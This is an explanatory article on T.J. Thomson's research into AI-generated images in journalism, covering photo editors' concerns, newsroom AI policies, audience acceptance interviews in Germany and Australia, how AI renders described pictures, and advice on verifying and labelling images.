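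The argument is strongest on jobs. News organisations had been cutting photographers for two decades before Midjourney existed, and Matich told QUT that fears about AI are "misdirected" because they hide the economic motives behind such cuts. In February 2025, Thomson similarly told the ADM+S Centre that the fears "reflect a long history of technologies impacting on human labour forces". Managers decide whether to replace a photographer, with AI or anything else. The authors therefore want outlets to make explicit commitments about replacing people with AI, and photographers to keep organising to protect their work. They also want audiences to help write newsroom policies.

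Copyright is not among the three threats, although the editors in the 2024 study ranked it third, and it is where generative AI differs most clearly from earlier technologies. Smartphones and social media took work from photographers, but smartphones could be built without photographers' archives. The Columbia Journalism Review reported on freelancers' objections to a new Wall Street Journal contract, at a time when the paper's owner, News Corp, had an agreement that let OpenAI train its technology on the company's publications. One photographer, who often documents immigrant communities, worried about his outtakes, the pictures he submits but the paper never prints. Editors normally check these for street addresses and name tags that could identify vulnerable people. He asked whether the outtakes might become training data, and the paper's management could not tell him.

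Other researchers disagree about how sharply AI images break with past practice. *A Rupture in Photojournalism Practices?*, based on 15 interviews with photo editors and photographers in Italy, found that the images could seem a continuation of existing trends in illustration. Dutch researchers who spoke to dozens of photo editors and other specialists were much more pessimistic. Writing for CFOM, a British centre for the study of media freedom, they described an era in which "the very fabric of visual evidence is unravelling". The groups disagree partly because they have different pictures in mind, since a synthetic drawing of a bitcoin continues an old practice but a synthetic photograph of a bombing undermines the reason for having photojournalists.

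Thomson himself has described the change in stronger terms. *Visual literacies in transition* (Thomson, Pfurtscheller and colleagues, 2025) called synthetic images "a paradigm shift in visual content production and interpretation". That seems at odds with the title *Old Threats, New Name?*, though the newer article also compares AI images with early photographs, which people once took for a mirror of reality. The two positions are compatible if generators provide new ways to exploit viewers' old habits. If so, *Old Threats, New Name?* is right about why people are vulnerable and who decides to cut jobs, but it understates what generators have changed.

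### Newsroom practice in 2026

Newsrooms have mostly kept to the limits the photo editors described. In 2026, DW Innovation's *The Visual AI Revolution That Isn't Yet*, from the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, found generated images in serious journalism "rare, bounded, and contested". The Slovak newspaper Dennik N and the American site The Bulwark use Midjourney for illustrations and are open about it. Deutsche Welle is testing whether AI can help turn satellite images and a witness's description into 3D models of places no camera can enter, such as a secret prison. Its editor-in-chief said in 2023 that the broadcaster saw no value in publishing photorealistic AI images.

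News outlets still have different rules on AI-generated images. *Local Differences, Global Lessons* (2025) compared the AI policies of ten news organisations. The Financial Times and the Norwegian newspaper VG prohibited photorealistic generated images, while Le Parisien, Der Spiegel and the Dutch news agency ANP allowed image generation. All ten required labels on AI output and human oversight of most or all AI use. In Australia, UTS (2025) interviewed editors and product managers at 14 news organisations in late 2024 and found that most experiments with AI were still behind the scenes.

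It is harder to say whether use is growing. *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of research on AI in journalism, reports that about 20.4 per cent of news practitioners use or experiment with generative AI for multimedia, including illustrations. In April 2024, Thomson had cited a figure of one in five from an Associated Press report. The review may well rely on the same survey, in which case the similar figures do not show that use stayed the same for two years.

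According to DW Innovation, the industry also has no standard for when or how prominently to label an AI image. Even with a standard, an outlet could label only what it knows to be synthetic. Melgar (2026), who manages editorial standards for news at the Australian broadcaster SBS, argues that journalists should also show audiences how they verify material. The 2020 review called for software that explains its results to journalists in plain words, and an outlet could pass those explanations on to its readers.

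## What do Thomson's audience studies and public writing say about AI in the news?

The photo editors' greatest fear was that AI images would deceive readers, but they could only guess at what readers notice and accept. In 2024 Thomson began asking readers. He wrote with Thomas and Rebecca Venema of the University of Amsterdam, in a conference abstract in Eder and Sjøvaag's *Artificial Intelligence in Journalism from a Global Perspective* (2025), that researchers had paid comparatively little attention to how audiences experience AI in the news. According to CAIS, he planned to use his fellowship in Bochum to learn what people want news organisations to do with AI, and then apply the answers to newsroom policies.

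Thomson's team interviewed 60 news consumers in Germany and Australia. A 2025 industry report and two 2026 journal articles appear to draw on the same 60 people, so they don't independently confirm one another's findings.

### The 2025 report

Thomson wrote RMIT University's *Generative AI & Journalism* (2025) with Thomas, Matich and Michelle Riedlinger, who studies digital media at QUT. Its 39 pages cover six research and engagement activities from 2022 to 2024, with fieldwork in seven countries. Much of it summarises earlier papers: the Midjourney portraits of journalists, the photo-editor interviews and the historical argument of *Old Threats, New Name?*. The audience interviews were new, as was a workshop where news organisations discussed their AI policies.

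Most of the seven countries are therefore those of the photo editors. The report's audience figures come from two countries, although the trade site MediaPost called the report a "global study".

A quarter of the audience members were confident they had come across generative AI in journalism, and a quarter were confident they had not. The other half suspected it or were unsure. In RMIT University's *AI-generated journalism falls short of audiences' expectations*, Thomson suggested that news organisations may disclose too little, or that audiences may not trust them.

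Thomson's team wrote in an article for The Conversation, republished by the ADM+S Centre as *Generative AI is already being used in journalism* (2025), that people most often encountered AI in the news when journalists reported on viral fakes, such as a picture of Princes William and Harry embracing at King Charles's coronation. A newsroom that exposes a fake isn't using AI to make its journalism, so fewer than a quarter may have knowingly seen a newsroom's own AI content, such as the generated illustrations that The Daily Telegraph runs with many of its opinion columns.

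Thomson and his three co-authors wrote in a Poynter article about their report that almost everyone (98 per cent) thought it important for news organisations to have AI policies. About a fifth expected journalists to use AI as little as possible. This group was especially concerned about jobs and did not want outlets to use AI to cut costs or repackage poor material.

The report ends with questions for newsrooms to consider, and the Poynter article turns its findings into advice. The article recommends that even a small outlet have an AI policy, and suggests a few clear bullet points. It gives two reasons: cameras and editing programs increasingly contain AI that staff do not know about, and outlets republish pictures from the public that they cannot verify. Because the interviewees liked concrete rules, the article contrasts The New York Times, which names three broad principles, with WIRED,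 which says what staff may do with headlines, story ideas, images and video.

### Which uses people accepted

The main journal article, CAIS's *News Audiences' Acceptance of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Journalism*, came out in April 2026. It has ten authors, including Thomson, Thomas, Venema and Anderson. They started from the technology acceptance model, a theory that people adopt a technology largely based on how useful and easy to use they think it is. The interviewers asked what each person knew about generative AI and had done with it. They then went through 23 ways journalists use it, or could, and asked how acceptable each was.

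The 2025 report groups these uses into three categories, presumably the three domains in the article's title: enriching and brainstorming, editing, and creating. People were most comfortable with enriching and brainstorming, such as transcribing an interview or suggesting how to cover a topic. Editing and creating came next, but acceptance varied widely within each domain. For instance, most people accepted AI-made icons for an infographic, but hardly anyone accepted an AI presenter of the kind the Indonesian channel TVOne introduced in 2023.

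MediaPost's *The AI Comfort Zone* took figures for three of the uses from the report. "B-roll" is background footage that plays while someone speaks.

| Use of AI | Comfortable | Comfortable, including with conditions | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making 3D models | 70.3% | 90.7% | The models are accurate |
| Making b-roll from a written description | 28.3% | 60.3% | Disclosure, generic content or no people shown |
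| Presenting news with a virtual presenter | 6.45% | 9.6% | Disclosure |

The 60.3 per cent comfort with b-roll reported by MediaPost probably combines people who said yes with people who said yes with conditions, since adding the 39.6 per cent who were uncomfortable gives 99.9. MediaPost describes comfort as jumping to 60.3 per cent under the right conditions, which makes it sound as if people in an experiment saw footage with and without a label.

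The percentages are also more precise than the sample allows. With no more than 60 people answering, 6.45 per cent can only be two people out of 31, and 9.6 per cent would then be three, so disclosure would have made the difference for one person. Still, the gap between a 3D model and a virtual presenter is far too wide to be due to a few answers.

People's comfort with AI images depended in large part on whether a picture could be mistaken for a record of something real. They preferred illustrations to photorealistic images, and were more comfortable with AI pictures of the distant past or future than of the present. A majority accepted the use of AI to animate historical photographs, which is surprising because the software has to invent movement that no camera recorded.

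They were also more comfortable with tools they knew. Many had blurred their background on a video call, so they did not mind a journalist blurring part of a picture. Those who had seen a word processor describe an image were more relaxed about journalists using AI to add keywords to photographs.

Familiarity is a poor guide to risk, though, as the team's examples show. An automatic description in someone's slides does little harm if it is wrong, but a wrong keyword on a news photograph could put the wrong person's name in a caption. People also tended to accept AI used behind the scenes, where it can still affect the news. The team found that some outlets give journalists software that drafts headlines and predicts how many subscriptions a story will bring in. Readers never see this software, so an editor who relied only on audience comfort would overlook that it gives journalists an incentive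 to make the news more emotional and polarising.

In *Expecting Humans, Encountering Machines*, Thomas, Thomson and colleagues (2026) analysed the interviews using expectancy violations theory, which deals with how people react when someone behaves unexpectedly. Participants saw journalism as human work and rejected AI that would do core reporting by itself. They considered any use of AI legitimate only if it was disclosed and overseen. They welcomed some surprises, such as AI making news more accessible or journalists more efficient. The article concludes that participants were judging their relationship with journalists as much as the technology.

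### What 60 interviews can establish

Long interviews are good for finding out why people object to something and what would change their minds. They also let a researcher explain a use of AI that someone has never heard of, which is hard to do in a questionnaire. But some people had therefore formed their opinions only minutes before giving them, and they may react differently when they come across the same use in a news story.

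Sixty interviews are too few to give reliable rates. A quarter of the participants were sure they had encountered AI in journalism, but even if all 60 had been chosen at random, the share among the public could be anywhere from about 14 to 36 per cent. The sample, split between two countries, is also too small to show that Germans and Australians differ.

The order of preferences is better supported, because other researchers have found much the same one. The Reuters Institute's *Unpacking audience concerns about AI and news*, which drew on separate interviews, found that people were most comfortable with AI used behind the scenes, less comfortable with its use to deliver news in new ways, and least comfortable with its use to create wholly new content. A mid-2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of six countries also found a preference for news led by humans. Only 12 per cent were comfortable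 with news made entirely by AI, according to *What the public wants*, an article on the trade site Journalism.co.uk. The six countries did not include Germany or Australia, the two Thomson studied, so the survey suggests that the pattern extends beyond them but can't be used to check his percentages.

A third of survey respondents used AI every week, about twice the share of a year earlier, yet most remained uneasy about fully automated news. This suggests that general experience with chatbots will not make people accept an AI newsreader. It is consistent with Thomson's finding that people were more comfortable with AI if they had used a similar tool for a similar task. The interviews cannot show whether that experience made people more comfortable, since people who like AI are more likely to have tried it in the first place.

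Views on AI in the news may also differ by age. Park and Thomson's *In the era of AI-generated news, readers value trust over customised content* used a 2025 Australian survey to look at AI that adapts news to the reader. Among people under 35, 24 per cent were interested in articles whose language level they could change, compared with 9 per cent of older people.

### How AI systems "see" pictures

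Thomson has also tried to explain to the public why AI images look the way they do. For a study in the journal *Visual Communication*, he asked a large language model to describe two sets of pictures made by people, hand-drawn illustrations and photographs. He then had an AI tool make pictures from the descriptions and compared them with the originals.

Thomson (2025) reported in *AI systems and humans 'see' the world differently* that the new images had brighter colours and more contrast. They were boxier than the drawings and more dramatic than the photographs. In one case, a single car became part of a long column. The written descriptions mostly left out colour, depth and perspective, and they omitted cultural clues such as Arabic or Hebrew lettering. They identified the drawings as illustrations but did not identify the photographs as photographs. Thomson concluded from this that AI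 tools treat photorealism as the default.

Some of this may result from putting pictures into words. If a description does not mention colour, the software has to choose one, as a human illustrator would. People describing a photograph also seldom mention that it is a photograph. To separate the effect of the software from that of the method, Thomson would need people to do the same two tasks. His explanation for the bright colours, that the training data contain many stock photographs, is plausible, but the comparison does not test it.

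The result is more useful as a warning to anyone who makes pictures this way, because the software fills in whatever the instructions leave out, usually with something generic. Thomson thinks audiences may find such images less authentic and engaging than pictures of specific conditions, which fits the dislike of stock photographs in his regional research. He still sees a use for AI in labelling large collections of images. In October 2025 he discussed the findings on the Sydney radio station 2SER, and in RMIT University's *Why we need to know more about how computers see the world* he called knowledge of these tools "an essential skill for understanding the contemporary world".

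That skill is the subject of his 2025 paper on visual literacies in the *Journal of Visual Literacy*. He wrote it with Daniel Pfurtscheller of the University of Innsbruck, Nataliia Laba of the University of Groningen, Katharina Christ of Germany's national institute for science communication, and Katharina Lobinger in Lugano, who had reviewed his first book. They describe making an image with AI as "co-production" between a person and software.

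Children learn early to express ideas through letters and drawings, and later to combine words with images. In *We teach young people to write* (2025), Thomson, Pfurtscheller and colleagues argue that schools should also teach them how to see. Thomson's definition of visual literacy already included making images. But with a generator, someone who cannot draw or use a camera can make a polished picture, so more of the skill lies in knowing what to ask for and noticing what the software has added.

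### Checking a suspect picture

Thomson mostly advises readers to check the source and the evidence rather than look for flaws. In the 2025 report, he and his co-authors tell people to find out whether an outlet has an AI policy, and to ask for one if it doesn't. They also advise readers to consider the evidence and how trustworthy the journalist or outlet has been before making decisions based on a story. In his earlier work on doctored photographs, he recommends reverse image searches.

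Suppose someone sees on social media the picture of William and Harry embracing at the coronation. By this advice, they would first check who posted it. An anonymous account that names no photographer has no track record to judge. They would then look for other evidence. Press photographers covered the coronation closely, and the brothers' quarrel was public knowledge, so newspapers everywhere would have printed pictures of a real embrace. A search for those pictures should instead turn up reports that the image is false, and a reverse image search may lead to the same reports, so the reader does not have to look for visual flaws in details such as fingers.

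This works because the event was famous. For a picture of a burning shed outside a country town, there may be no other photographs or reports to check against. A reverse image search would find nothing whether the picture was generated or a neighbour had taken it ten minutes earlier. The reader would have to rely on whoever published it, which is hard when local outlets post pictures without a credit, as Thomson found they usually did on social media.

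Research on attention gives good reason not to rely on spotting AI images by eye. In Interalia Magazine's *AI-generated images can exploit how your mind works*, a cognitive psychologist explains that people scrolling on a phone take in the gist of a picture and miss small inconsistencies, especially ones they are not looking for. AI images are also becoming harder to spot, according to the article. The bright colours and boxy shapes in Thomson's own study would be a poor test for AI images, since many stock photographs are just as bright and a forger can ask for duller colours.

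The common technical advice to check a picture's metadata, the data a camera stores in the file, is weak as well. Real photographs lose their metadata on platforms that strip it, as Facebook and Twitter did at the time of Thomson's 2020 review. Yet in the version that Ocean State Media published, the psychologist suggests that missing metadata may mean that AI made the picture.

Even a perfect AI detector could not establish whether an event took place as described, which is what readers usually want to know. Most of the journalists Thomson's team interviewed did not know how much AI their cameras and editing programs already contained. A detector could correctly find traces of AI in a photograph of a real event, and correctly find none in a misplaced photograph like the Townsville alligator. Thomson's advice to check the source and look for other evidence addresses whether the event happened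 as described, and it still applies as image generators improve.

### What publishers should disclose

Few readers will do this much checking, so they rely largely on what publishers tell them. The audience members wanted a notice at the beginning of a piece, always in the same position. For pictures, they wanted the label on the image itself rather than in the caption. This would help address the photo editors' worry that readers skip captions.

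Some wanted a single symbol that every outlet would use. Others suggested saving space on small screens with an explanation that appears when a reader moves a mouse or finger over the picture. The symbol seems better for images that people share, because it can stay on a copy of the picture, while the explanation would be lost in a screenshot.

Many also expected outlets to state how much of a piece came from a person and how much from a computer. That would be difficult and could mislead readers. Software may adjust every part of a phone photograph without changing what it shows, but one invented figure in a crowd can make a picture false even if it takes up only 2 per cent of the image. Readers would learn more from a short statement of what the AI did than from a percentage.

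Judging by the figures for the virtual presenter, disclosure will not make every use acceptable. People also expected someone to check AI content before publication. Some wanted only trained journalists to use the tools, or no AI at all on high-risk subjects such as elections. UTS found that by late 2024 a few Australian newsrooms were already using synthetic voices to read weather reports and articles aloud, which went further than some of these people would like.

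An outlet can also disclose only its own use of AI. Apple suspended its automatic news summaries after one contained the false claim that Luigi Mangione, a murder suspect in the United States, had killed himself. The alert named the BBC as its source, but a label on the BBC's own website would not have warned people who read the alert.
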